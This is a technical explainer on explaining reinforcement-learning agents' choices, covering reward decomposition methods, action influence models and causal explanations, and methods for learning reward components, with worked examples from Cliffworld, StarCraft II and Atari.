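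Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the update does become a contraction after a finite number of steps, with the correct component values as its fixed point. They leave the full proof to a longer version of the paper. The intuition is that once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing. From then on, each component only has to learn the value of one fixed policy, and the update for that is a contraction.

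This intuition assumes that every state has a single best action. The tied fork has two optimal policies. Waiting has components of 9 and 0 under one and 0 and 9 under the other, so the learned components could keep switching while the total stays at 9. Near-ties cause a milder version of this problem in practice, because a small change in training can change the agent's next action and lead to a very different explanation.

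The theorem also applies only to tables with a separate entry for each state-action pair. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues use drDQN, a deep Q-network with a separate output for each reward type. Like drQ, it picks the next action with the highest total, but the convergence proof does not cover it because an update for one state also changes the network's outputs for other states.

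Each of HRA's components can ignore much of the state, but a drQ component depends on which action has the highest total, and the whole state can affect that. Laroche and colleagues point out that their guarantee no longer holds when components receive only part of the state, although the rule converged in all their experiments.

### Comparing learned values with exact ones

In most tasks nobody knows the true component Q-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore built Cliffworld, a grid small enough to compute the values exactly. Its cells can contain cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, with one reward type for each. Falling off a cliff gives a reward of −10, gold gives 10, and the two treasures give 1 and 15. An episode ends at a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy is to walk around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

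At several points in training, the researchers computed the exact component Q-values of the agent's current greedy policy and measured the average error of the learned ones. The deep versions of drQ and decomposed SARSA both learned the best policy, and their errors fell almost to zero. HRA's errors stayed large, and it failed to learn the task.

In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its treasure component was similar for all actions, but its gold component predicted extra gold for every action except going up to the treasure, which would end the episode. The gold prediction was based on the agent going back for the gold, while the treasure prediction was based on it going up next. As at the fork, the agent kept postponing a choice because it counted both rewards.

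The accuracy of drQ in Cliffworld is good evidence that the rule works as the theorem predicts, but weak evidence about deep networks, because the networks in this test were linear and had one input for each cell, which makes them effectively tables.

For Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used a network with a hidden layer and had no exact values for comparison. The HRA agent never learned to land. It crashed by toppling over or flying out of the frame. An RDX computed shortly before a crash showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

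HRA also learned impossible values for some components in Lunar Lander. Rewards such as the speed penalty can only be negative, so their correct Q-values are never above zero, but the researchers found huge positive estimates. They traced the problem to Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's updates. Early in training, Adam's steps could push the estimate for a penalty component slightly above zero. Later targets were computed from these estimates, so the error compounded.

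Decomposing the Q-value gives a designer a simple check for this kind of error. A positive value is obviously wrong in a component that contains only penalties, but the error is hard to see in an ordinary Q-value, which can correctly be positive or negative.

### Why an agent expected to hit its own side

Decomposed SARSA did well in Cliffworld, but it can mislead when exploration is dangerous. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for a small strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants each turn. The map holds enemy and friendly objects, and the agent loses points for damaging friendly ones. The agent learned six components by decomposed SARSA with a discount factor of 0.9, while the exploration rate ε fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

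After 30,000 games the agent played well and never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other option. Yet its components for friendly damage were often highly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues found that exploration caused this. During training the agent sometimes attacked a random quadrant, and SARSA includes the friendly damage from these random attacks in its estimates. The researchers switched exploration off after training, which stopped the random attacks but left the estimates unchanged.

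A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. If an agent acts at random one turn in ten and half the quadrants hold friendly objects, it hits its own side about one turn in twenty. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future turns count as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 turns, so the expected discounted total is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 accidents. If each accident loses 100 points, the value of every action includes a penalty of 45 points for accidents that the finished agent will not have.

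Both actions carry much the same penalty, so the penalty would largely cancel in an RDX. It would not cancel if one action prolonged the game and the other ended it, because a longer game leaves more time for imagined accidents. The trained agent still chooses actions by these totals, so its excessive caution can affect what it does. Of the 124 people in the study, 8 noticed the problem, and all 8 had seen the reward bars.

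Juozapaitis and colleagues note that an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent can learn those values only by trying the actions. Training with less exploration is therefore not a solution.

Another option is to freeze the finished policy and learn a new set of components for it, using the policy's own choice as the next action in each update. The new components would be accurate predictions, but the agent did not use them to choose its actions. For the HRA robot at the fork, they would correctly value waiting at 0 and going to the ward at 10, so they would not explain why it waits.

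### When a separate network chooses the action

In an actor-critic agent, the actor rather than the critic chooses the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to split the critic into one output for each reward type. The designer trains each output on its own reward and adds the outputs together to train the actor.

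SAC-D applies the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint of a robot. In each update, it samples the next action from the actor. All the components therefore describe the same policy, the actor's current one, so HRA's conflict between components cannot arise.

SAC gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which stops it from settling on one behaviour too early. This bonus is part of what the actor maximises, so SAC-D gives it a separate component. Without that component, the explanation would not add up to the value used to train the actor.

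SAC also trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimate, to counter a tendency to overestimate. SAC-D takes all its components from the copy with the lower total. For example, if one copy estimates 6 and 4 for two components and the other estimates 4 and 5, SAC-D uses the second copy, whose total is 9. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would give 4 + 4 = 8, which is below both totals. MacGlashan and colleagues found that choosing by total worked better. As with drQ, the choice has to be based on the sum, because the actor optimises the sum.

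Learning many values is harder than learning one. A naive version of SAC-D did clearly worse than SAC over eight simulated control tasks. With the correction just described and a method that balances the components' conflicting updates, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC. However, in one task it ran only 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC. Without the balancing method, it failed badly in a task with a four-legged robot. Episodes in that task rarely ended early, and when they did, the components' predictions were far off. The researchers suggest that ordinary SAC was less affected because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total.

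They also compared components with the rewards the agent later collected, which works even when exact values are unavailable. In Lunar Lander, most predictions matched well, but the predicted landing reward stopped changing after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's input does not change in the meantime, so the critic could not predict how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the rocket stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.

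The crash component, which should never be positive, drifted above zero in this agent too. The researchers capped its training targets at zero and penalised positive predictions. Performance stayed the same, but the values became easier to interpret.

SAC trains the actor to choose actions to which the critic gives a high total, so a component that was very high for an action probably helped to shape the actor. But the actor may lag behind the critic, and it doesn't have to choose the action with the highest total. The totals for the two actions are therefore worth comparing first. If the critic gives the rejected action a higher total, the critic's components cannot explain why the actor chose the other one.

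SAC-D also has a milder form of the SARSA problem. Its components describe an actor that samples its actions from a distribution, but during evaluation the trained agent always took the centre of that distribution. The difference matters most where a slightly wrong action has serious consequences.

MacGlashan and colleagues also warn about reweighting the components. Because the total is a weighted sum, a designer can double the weight of collisions and recompute the total without any training, but the result is the value of the *old* policy under the new weights. An agent retrained with those weights might behave quite differently.

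### Agents without Q-values

Many current agents have no Q-values to decompose. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is common in training language models, usually has a critic that estimates only the value of a state, meaning the total reward expected from there on. Splitting this value by reward type would show how much of each type of reward to expect from that state, but not why the agent chooses one action over another.

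The critic also plays a different part in training with PPO, where the actor learns from how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that subtracting a term that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged. An error in such a term makes training noisier without favouring any particular action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore say their approach is less informative for methods that train the policy on the rewards actually collected.

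In a language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the model as the actor and an added value output as the critic. Because adding a token determines the next state, one could in principle still compare two tokens by adding each to the text separately and comparing the critic's values for the two results. If the critic had one output per reward type, the differences would form an RDX.

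Current critics are poorly suited to this. *T1* (2026), for example, trains a language-model agent with a critic as large as the agent, but the critic outputs a single number. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end of a response, standard training gives the critic the same target at every token. This makes it hard for the critic to learn which token determined the reward.

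Other methods use no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. When there are several rewards, it normally adds them up first. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that this discards the trade-offs between the rewards, since responses with the same total get the same score even if their individual rewards differ.

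*GDPO* (2026) keeps more of this information by rescaling each reward within the group before adding them up. Suppose four responses score (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) for correctness and brevity. GRPO treats the first two alike because both total 1. Rescaling each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before adding gives them totals of −0.42 and −0.73. The short but wrong response now counts as worse because most of the group was correct. These separate scores show how a finished response compared with others in training, but not the model's expected rewards when it chose a particular token.

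*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) builds the actor and the critic from several parts each and weights both sets of parts with the same numbers. This ties the critic's values directly to the actor, which SAC-D does not do. But the agent learns the parts itself, so they have no ready meaning such as "deliveries" or "collisions".

Very little published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to use reward components to explain a language model's individual choices. Cheng and colleagues call explaining reinforcement learning in language models an open challenge, and most newer work on splitting rewards is meant to improve training.

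## How does an action influence model answer "why" and "why not"?

Reward decomposition shows how much of each type of reward an agent expects from an action, but not how the action would produce that reward. A robot may expect more deliveries on the left because the left corridor leads to a lift, or because it is shorter. An action influence model is a graph of causes and effects in which a person can trace an action to the things it changes, and from there to the agent's rewards.

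### Structural causal models

An action influence model is a kind of structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables, while the values of exogenous variables come from outside the model. Drawing an arrow to each endogenous variable from the variables used to compute it produces a causal graph.

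*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) uses a forest fire as an example. Lightning, a lit match and the fire are endogenous variables, while the dryness of the wood and the oxygen supply are exogenous. If the wood is dry and there is enough oxygen, the equation for the fire is that the forest burns if lightning strikes or someone lights a match.

The equations also apply to events that did not happen. Suppose lightning struck and nobody lit a match. Without the lightning, the equation gives no fire, so the lightning was a cause. This test fails if someone also lit a match, because the forest would still have burned if either the lightning or the match had been absent. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an "actual cause" handles such cases by letting the test fix other variables at different values. If the match is fixed as unlit, the fire again depends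 on the lightning, so the lightning can be identified as a cause.

### Attaching actions to the arrows

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, added the agent's actions to this kind of model. In an action influence model, each arrow is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The equation $F_{X.A}$ gives the effect of action $A$ on variable $X$. The reward variables are the sinks of the graph, which means that no arrows lead out of them.

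Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and try to destroy the enemy's base. The researchers used a reduced version with nine state variables and four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Barracks train marines, and supply depots raise the number of marines a player may have. One path through the graph is

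$$W\xrightarrow{\text{build depot}}S\xrightarrow{\text{train marine}}A_n\xrightarrow{\text{attack}}D_u,\,D_b$$

where $W$ is the number of workers, $S$ the number of supply depots, $A_n$ the number of the agent's own units, and $D_u$ and $D_b$ the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The number of barracks, $B$, also has an arrow to $A_n$. Supply depots and barracks affect the number of units only when the agent trains marines, so the equation for that effect is $F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B)$, where $A_m$ is the action of training a marine.

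*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes an action influence model as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action. With four actions and nine variables, it could need up to 36 equations. The number of equations grows with the number of actions, so the approach does not work when actions are continuous.

Madumal and colleagues build and use the model in three phases. They first draw the graph by hand. They argue that stating which variables affect which is much easier than specifying exactly how the environment behaves, and that they can test the graph against data. But Saulières considers the handmade graph a shortcoming, and later researchers have tried to learn the graph from data.

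The second phase fits the equations while the agent trains. After every step, the program stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of records and uses regression to fit the equations for the actions in them. A record in which the agent built a supply depot updates only $F_{S.A_s}(W)$, the equation for that action's effect on the number of depots. The researchers tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Linear regression was usually good enough and took a fraction of a second.

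In the third phase, the program answers questions by following paths through the graph.

### Answering "why?"

The *complete explanation* of an action is the causal chain from the action to every reward it can lead to. A depth-first search starts at the head, which is the first variable the action affects, and follows the arrows until it has reached all the connected reward variables, called sinks. The explanation lists the head, the sinks and every variable in between, each with its value in the current state.

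Complete explanations can be very long in a large graph. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a *minimally complete explanation*, which keeps only the head, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards. The head gives the immediate reason for the action. The variables immediately before the rewards represent the agent's goal, and psychologists have found that goals are especially important when people explain actions.

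Suppose turning left takes the delivery robot into the left corridor, then to the lift, up to the third floor and to the ward, where it makes a delivery. The complete explanation lists all these steps. The minimally complete explanation includes only the left corridor, the ward and the delivery. For building a supply depot, the two explanations are the same because the number of units is the only variable between the depots and the rewards.

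In reward decomposition, the minimal sufficient explanation drops reward types whose differences are too small to be needed, whereas a minimally complete explanation drops variables because of their position in the chain. The minimally complete explanation would omit the lift even if the robot turned left only because the right-hand corridor has no lift.

In both explanations, the program lists the variables because the graph contains a path through them. It doesn't apply Halpern and Pearl's test for an actual cause, so it doesn't check whether the reward would disappear if a variable on the path had a different value.

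### Answering "why not?"

To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program compares two minimally complete explanations. The first explains the action the agent took, using the variables' current values. The second explains the rejected action, using a "counterfactual instantiation" of the variables, which is meant to represent the best conditions for choosing that action. The program keeps the variables whose values differ and adds the rewards that the chosen action leads to.

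In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks, "Why not build barracks?" The relevant values are:

| Variable | Current state | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | **1** | **3** |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Own units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed enemy units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed enemy buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs. A sentence template turns this difference into the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A reader can infer that the agent is short of depots, although the answer leaves out the numbers 1 and 3.

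The part about the goal does not help explain the preference, because building barracks also leads to more units, and through them to the same destroyed units and buildings. In a reward difference explanation, a benefit that both actions share equally would cancel out. The action influence model does not cancel shared benefits, because it compares the values of variables rather than the reward each action would bring.

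It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the definition, variables before the rejected action keep their current values, and variables after it take the values the equations predict. Supply depots do not come after barracks in the chain, so their number should stay at 1. The researchers call 3 the optimal value but do not derive it.

The "optimal" number of supply depots most likely comes from the equation for depots, whose only input is the number of workers. If the agent usually had about three depots by the time it had 12 workers, the regression would predict 3. "Optimal" would then only mean typical of this agent's games, so if an agent habitually built too many depots, the surplus would look optimal.

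### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by task prediction, reasoning that a model that cannot predict the agent's next action is no use for explaining the agent. Their algorithm runs every equation on the current state and, for each equation, computes the absolute difference between the variable's current and predicted values. It then predicts the action whose equation has the largest difference.

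Suppose the equations predict 3 supply depots where the agent has 1, 2.5 barracks where it has 2, and 23 units where it has 22. The differences are 2, 0.5 and 1. The difference is largest for supply depots, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will build one. The researchers reason that a well-trained agent will correct whatever is furthest from where it should be, and they describe this as an approximation.

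The algorithm is rough. It ignores whether a value is above or below the prediction, so it also implies that an agent with 5 depots will build another when the equation predicts 3, which would take the agent further from the prediction. The differences also depend on the units of measurement, so a variable that runs into the hundreds can easily outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1 unless they are rescaled first.

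The researchers measured the accuracy over 100 episodes after training, in StarCraft II and five standard test environments:

| Environment | Variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 / 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
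| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

The researchers attribute the low accuracy in BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, to its continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately. They found that the model did best in environments with a clear causal structure, such as StarCraft II. Krajna and colleagues consider poor task prediction a general problem with the structural equations.

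These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. Random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but only a sixth of the time in Taxi. If an agent takes one action most of the time, always guessing that action could do well, but the results table doesn't include the accuracy of that guess.

Task prediction also tests a different part of the model from the one used to answer "why" questions. The prediction algorithm uses the equations, but a "why" answer contains only the current values of the variables on a path through the graph. Replacing all the equations with arbitrary ones would not change any "why" answer. The 94.7% result in StarCraft II is therefore evidence about the equations and the rule for picking an action, but not about the "why" explanations.

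### The agent's policy is missing

A more serious objection is that a "why" answer leaves out the agent's policy. By Madumal and colleagues' definitions, the answer depends only on the graph, the action and the current values of the variables. Two agents that take the same action in the same state therefore get the same explanation, even if their reasons differ.

Suppose three agents build a supply depot in the same state. The first plays well and is preparing to train marines, the second picks its actions at random, and the third has learned to build depots but never attacks. The action influence model gives the same explanation for all three, which is that the agent wants more supply depots in order to destroy enemy units and buildings. This is false of the random agent, which has no such goal. It is also false of the third agent, because the model's arrow from units to destroyed buildings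 belongs to the attack action, which that agent never takes.

Madumal and colleagues' 2020 paper does not draw this conclusion, but the same four researchers criticise their model on similar grounds in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They write that its structural equations represent the environment rather than the policy, so the explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

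The answer does not even show that the action was a good idea, because the program does not compare it with any other action before answering a "why" question. A bad action also gets a reason, as long as the graph has a path from it to a reward. The program would give the same sentence for an agent that wasted money on a 31st supply depot as for one that badly needed its second.

An explanation that makes every action sound purposeful is least reliable for actions that surprise people, because these are more likely than usual to be mistakes. People often ask about such actions. For a very good agent, an account of an action's effects on rewards may be close to the truth, since the agent does choose its actions for those effects.

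"Why not" answers are harder to classify because they use the fitted equations. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) says a causal dynamics model aims to capture transition rules that hold whatever policy the agent uses. One such rule would be that building a supply depot adds one to the number of depots. An equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers isn't such a rule, because the relation between the two depends on how the agent plays. The policy can therefore affect a "why not" answer through the training data, but the answer still doesn't show how the agent made this choice.

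Explaining why an agent chose an action requires a model of the agent, which differs from a model of its environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines an environment model as predicting observations from actions and an agent model as predicting actions from observations. It shows that, in general, no simple construction relates the two.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) includes the policy by modelling the computation that produces it. The variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the values of states and, in the final layer, whether the policy picks each action in each state. A cause of turning left is then something that, had it been different, would have changed the robot's choice. In the robot's first story, lowering the chance of a delivery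 on the left from 70% to 50% reduces the value of turning left to 10 − 2 = 8. Turning right is worth 10, so the robot would turn right instead. The 70% chance is therefore a cause of its choice to turn left.

The researchers also build a simpler model for a fixed policy, which tests whether changing part of the state would change the action. Both models would give different results for the three StarCraft agents if their policies differed in the relevant way. But the model with rewards and transitions describes an agent that computes its policy from known probabilities. The researchers prove that this model is exact for problems with a limited number of steps and offer approximations for others. A trained neural network does not choose actions this way, so applying the model to one requires an assumption about how closely the network matches it.

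Yu and colleagues use the policy at a different point, when they build a causal chain. They simulate several steps into the future, with the agent's policy choosing every action after the one being explained. In a StarCraft II task with a reward for each new marine, the chain for building a supply depot includes the agent's later steps of building barracks and training marines. If an agent never trained marines, its chain would never reach the reward. The explanation therefore depends on what the agent will do next, but not on how it chose the first action.

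*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) mentions a newer approach by Kekić and colleagues, who learn a small causal model that responds to interventions as the whole reinforcement learning system does.

### How people explained the agent

Before changing their model, Madumal and his co-authors studied how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people watched agents play StarCraft II. Ten saw only the play, ten also received explanations like those of Khan and colleagues, and ten also received explanations from the action influence model. In each of eight further rounds, they watched new play, predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation of its behaviour, producing 240 explanations in total.

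The researchers labelled the concepts in people's explanations by hand. People referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game, such as the number of barracks. References to time came third, mostly to what the agent would do later. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. All three groups used causal language, including the group that had seen no explanations. By the researchers' count, none of 11 earlier methods, including the action influence model, covered future actions.

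The study's design may have encouraged people to write about the future, because they had to predict the agent's next action immediately before explaining its behaviour, on the same page. The explanations people write are also not necessarily the ones that help them most. Still, in a game where each building makes new actions possible, it is hard to explain why the agent constructs a building without mentioning what the building is for.

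Psychologists call this pattern an *opportunity chain*: A enables B, and B causes C. For example, water from a storm freezes on a road, which makes it possible for a driver to slip, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft II, building barracks enables the agent to train marines. The researchers call the later action in such a chain the *distal action*. It lies in the future, unlike a distal cause in psychology, which lies far back in the past.

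### A decision tree in place of the policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* keeps the handmade causal graph but replaces the equations with a decision tree that imitates the agent. The tree checks a series of conditions on the state, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks, and each series of results leads to a "leaf" with an action. The researchers train the tree on pairs of states and actions stored while the agent was learning. They allow it only as many leaves as the agent has actions, which keeps the explanations short.

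To answer "why?", the program follows the current state through the tree and notes which variables the tree tests along the way. It keeps only those that are also on the action's causal chain and adds the rewards at the end of the chain. In the researchers' example, the tree's reasons for building a supply depot are that the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks. Building a depot affects the later number of units but not the number of barracks, so the final explanation is that the agent has 4 units and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

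The filter is meant to remove causally irrelevant variables, but it can remove the real reason for a choice. The tree tested the number of barracks, and a different number could have led to a different action, even if the action doesn't affect that number. Suppose the delivery robot turns left because the right-hand corridor is crowded. Turning left doesn't affect the crowd, so the crowd is not on the causal chain and the filter would delete it.

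For a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change to the state that would lead the tree to the other action. It starts with the test nearest the leaf and moves the variable just past the threshold. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks and at most 5 units, and builds a supply depot. The last test in the tree was whether the agent had more than 2 barracks. Changing the number of barracks to 1.99 changes the tree's output to building barracks, so the explanation contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99. Since barracks come in whole numbers, this means that the agent would have built another if it had two or fewer.

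This is a much better answer than the one about supply depots because it is about what the person asked and gives a condition under which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. Anyone with access to the agent can check that condition by putting the agent in a similar state with two barracks.

### Predicting the action that comes later

Another learned model predicts the distal action, and the total reward to expect from it, from the agent's recent states and actions. This model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It is small, with a hidden layer of 10 units. The program adds the predicted action to the explanation only if it belongs to the causal chain of the agent's current action.

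In the researchers' example, the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The original action influence model answers that the agent trains a marine to have more units, in order to destroy enemy units and buildings. The new model answers that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training a marine enables it to attack. Mentioning the attack makes the explanation much easier to follow, because marines must attack to destroy anything.

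The researchers do not explain how they got the optimal number of 18 from the tree. According to the tree, the agent had 10 units and would have built barracks with only 5. An explanation based on those values would be that the agent already has enough units and does not need more barracks yet.

### How closely the tree matches the agent

The researchers tested the decision tree in the same six environments, again by counting how often it predicted the agent's next action. They also tested a tree without a limit on its size. The last column compares the small tree with the most accurate set of structural equations in each environment:

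| Environment | Small tree | Unlimited tree | Gain of small tree over best equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 97.4% | 86.0% | +2.7 points |
| CartPole | 96.8% | 97.1% | +10.8 |
| MountainCar | 88.7% | 86.8% | +19.0 |
| Taxi | 82.4% | 86.2% | +8.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.8% | 72.9% | +0.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 68.0% | 69.3% | +11.1 |

The small tree did better than the equations in every environment, though only slightly in Lunar Lander. Removing the size limit made little difference in most environments but lowered the score by 11 points in StarCraft II, probably because a tree that keeps growing also learns chance patterns in its training data. In CartPole, the small tree has two leaves, so it tests only one condition, yet it matches the agent's choice almost 97% of the time.

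Unlike the earlier accuracy figures, these apply directly to the explanations, because the same tree makes the predictions and supplies the reasons. The tree chooses a different action from the agent in 27% of steps in Lunar Lander and 32% in BipedalWalker. In those steps, the tree's reasons must be wrong because its path leads to an action the agent didn't take.

The small tree may also have no leaf for an action the agent rarely takes, because using that leaf for a common action improves the tree's accuracy more. Rare actions, such as an emergency stop, are often the ones people most want explained. The training data also causes errors. The program collects it while the agent is still learning, so the tree also imitates earlier versions of the policy and any random actions the agent took to explore.

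A tree can also match the agent's actions but not its reasons. If the right-hand corridor is crowded only at lunchtime, a tree that splits on the time of day may predict the robot's turns just as well as one that splits on the crowd. The explanation would then be that the robot turns left because it is noon, and its owner would discover the mistake only when the corridor was empty at noon or crowded at three. High accuracy on ordinary episodes is not enough to rule out this error, but we can do so by changing one variable at a time and watching what the agent does.

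## Where do the reward components and the causal graph come from?

A person supplies the list of reward types for reward decomposition and the causal graph for an action influence model. A different list or graph can give a different explanation of the same action by the same agent.

### One reward, several explanations

In the first story at the fork, the delivery robot expects 14 from deliveries and −2 from collisions on the left, and 10 and 0 on the right. Its designer split the reward by event, but could also have split it by who is affected. Suppose the deliveries are for patients, and the only people the robot might hit are patients in the left corridor. A "patients" component then contains both the deliveries and the collisions, and a "staff" component is zero for both turns. The table shows the reward difference explanation (RDX) for turning left rather than right under this split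 and three others:

| Split of the reward | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliveries / collisions | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| patients / staff | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| half of every reward / the other half | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| deliveries, plus 5 for turning left / collisions, minus 5 for turning left | +9 | −7 | +2 |

The total reward is the same in every row, so an agent that learns correct values and picks the highest total behaves the same way under all four splits. (An agent trained with HRA's rule might not, because that rule assumes a separate next action for each component.)

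But the explanations are very different. When the reward is split by event, the robot accepts more collisions in return for more deliveries. When it is split by people, turning left has no disadvantage, and the minimal sufficient explanation is empty. Both charts are correct, but an owner who saw only the second would not learn that the left corridor is more dangerous. In the last row, the extra 5 points cancel in the total, but if the designer still called the components "deliveries" and "collisions", the danger would look much greater in the chart than it is.

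The labels are therefore part of the explanation, and we can't check them with the arithmetic. Some splits have no natural labels. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a split into two channels, one added and one subtracted, to keep the values in the range that a mathematical function accepts.

### Learning the split from the total reward

Whoever wrote the reward function can usually split it into components by hand. But many environments, including Atari games, return only the total reward, so researchers have tried to learn the components. Infinitely many splits add up to the same total, so a learning method needs a further criterion for choosing one.

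Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer components whose best actions differ. They use distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network outputs a probability distribution over the discounted total reward rather than its average. Their network outputs a distribution for each of two or three components, called channels, and combines the distributions as if the channels were independent. If one channel gives 0 or 2 with equal probability and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability one quarter.

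To keep channels $i$ and $j$ apart, the program finds the best action for each of them, $a_i$ and $a_j$, and compares the distributions $F$ of the total reward after those two actions. Training maximises the difference between them:

$$J_{ij}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(s,a_i)\,\|\,F(s,a_j)\big),\qquad a_i=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[Z_i(s,a)]$$

Here $Z_i$ is the discounted total from channel $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Splitting a reward into two equal halves gets no bonus, because both halves always have the same best action.

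In six Atari games, this agent learned better than Rainbow, an advanced variant of the DQN. In Seaquest, one channel was high when the player's submarine surfaced to drop off divers and refill its oxygen, and the other was high when the submarine shot sharks. When the researchers made the agent choose actions using only the shark channel, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen.

Lin and colleagues named these channels after looking at saliency maps and at how the agent played when following each channel. They describe the surface channel in one place as refilling oxygen and in another as surviving and rescuing divers, which are different goals. Training compares only the channels' total with the game's score, so the data can't show which name is right. They also call the individual sub-rewards "arbitrary".

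A year later, several of the same researchers tried a different criterion in *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), based on which features of the state each component depends on. In their test game, Monster-Treasure, the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a moving monster. The treasure reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster penalty only on those of the agent and the monster. If each component were half the total reward, both would depend on all three positions.

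RD2 learns a mask for each component, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. If $\hat s_i$ is the part of the state that mask $i$ lets through and $\hat r_i$ is the reward predicted from it, training minimises

$$w_1\Big(r-\sum_i \hat r_i\Big)^2+w_2\sum_i H(\hat s_i)-w_3\sum_{i\neq j}H(\hat s_i\mid \hat s_j)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of information, and the $w$'s are weights. The squared term makes the components add up to the reward. The $w_2$ term keeps each component's features few, and the $w_3$ term favours components that use information the others lack. In practice, the program estimates the entropies from the masks.

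In Monster-Treasure, RD2 recovered the true components from the total reward alone. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, but RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. RD2 also learned faster than Rainbow and the earlier method in the Atari games tested.

It split the reward less cleanly in Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for catching a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In two example catches, the gopher channel received about 0.6 and the hole channel more than 0.2. An explanation using these components would credit hole-filling with over a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher.

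RD2's criterion also rules out some splits that a designer might want, because it requires that no component's features be a subset of another's. Lunar Lander's fuel penalties for the main and side engines both depend on the action rather than the state, so the criterion gives no way to separate them.

### Masks for each component

RD2's masks also indicate which features of the state each reward component depends on, which an RDX does not show. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extend this idea in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They learn an image mask for each component, which a person can view next to that component's bar.

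The training objective has three main requirements. Each masked image should be enough to predict its component of the reward, it should contain as little other information as possible, and different masks should share little information. A further term discourages the network from relying on things that do not affect play, such as the score display. The program alters the part of the image showing the score and trains the network to keep its internal representation the same.

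One version, R-Mask, learns the reward components from the total reward. Another, Q-Mask, receives the true components from the environment and learns only the masks. In a Gopher state where the farmer earned both rewards at once, R-Mask predicted 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the ground, close to the true 0.8 and 0.15.

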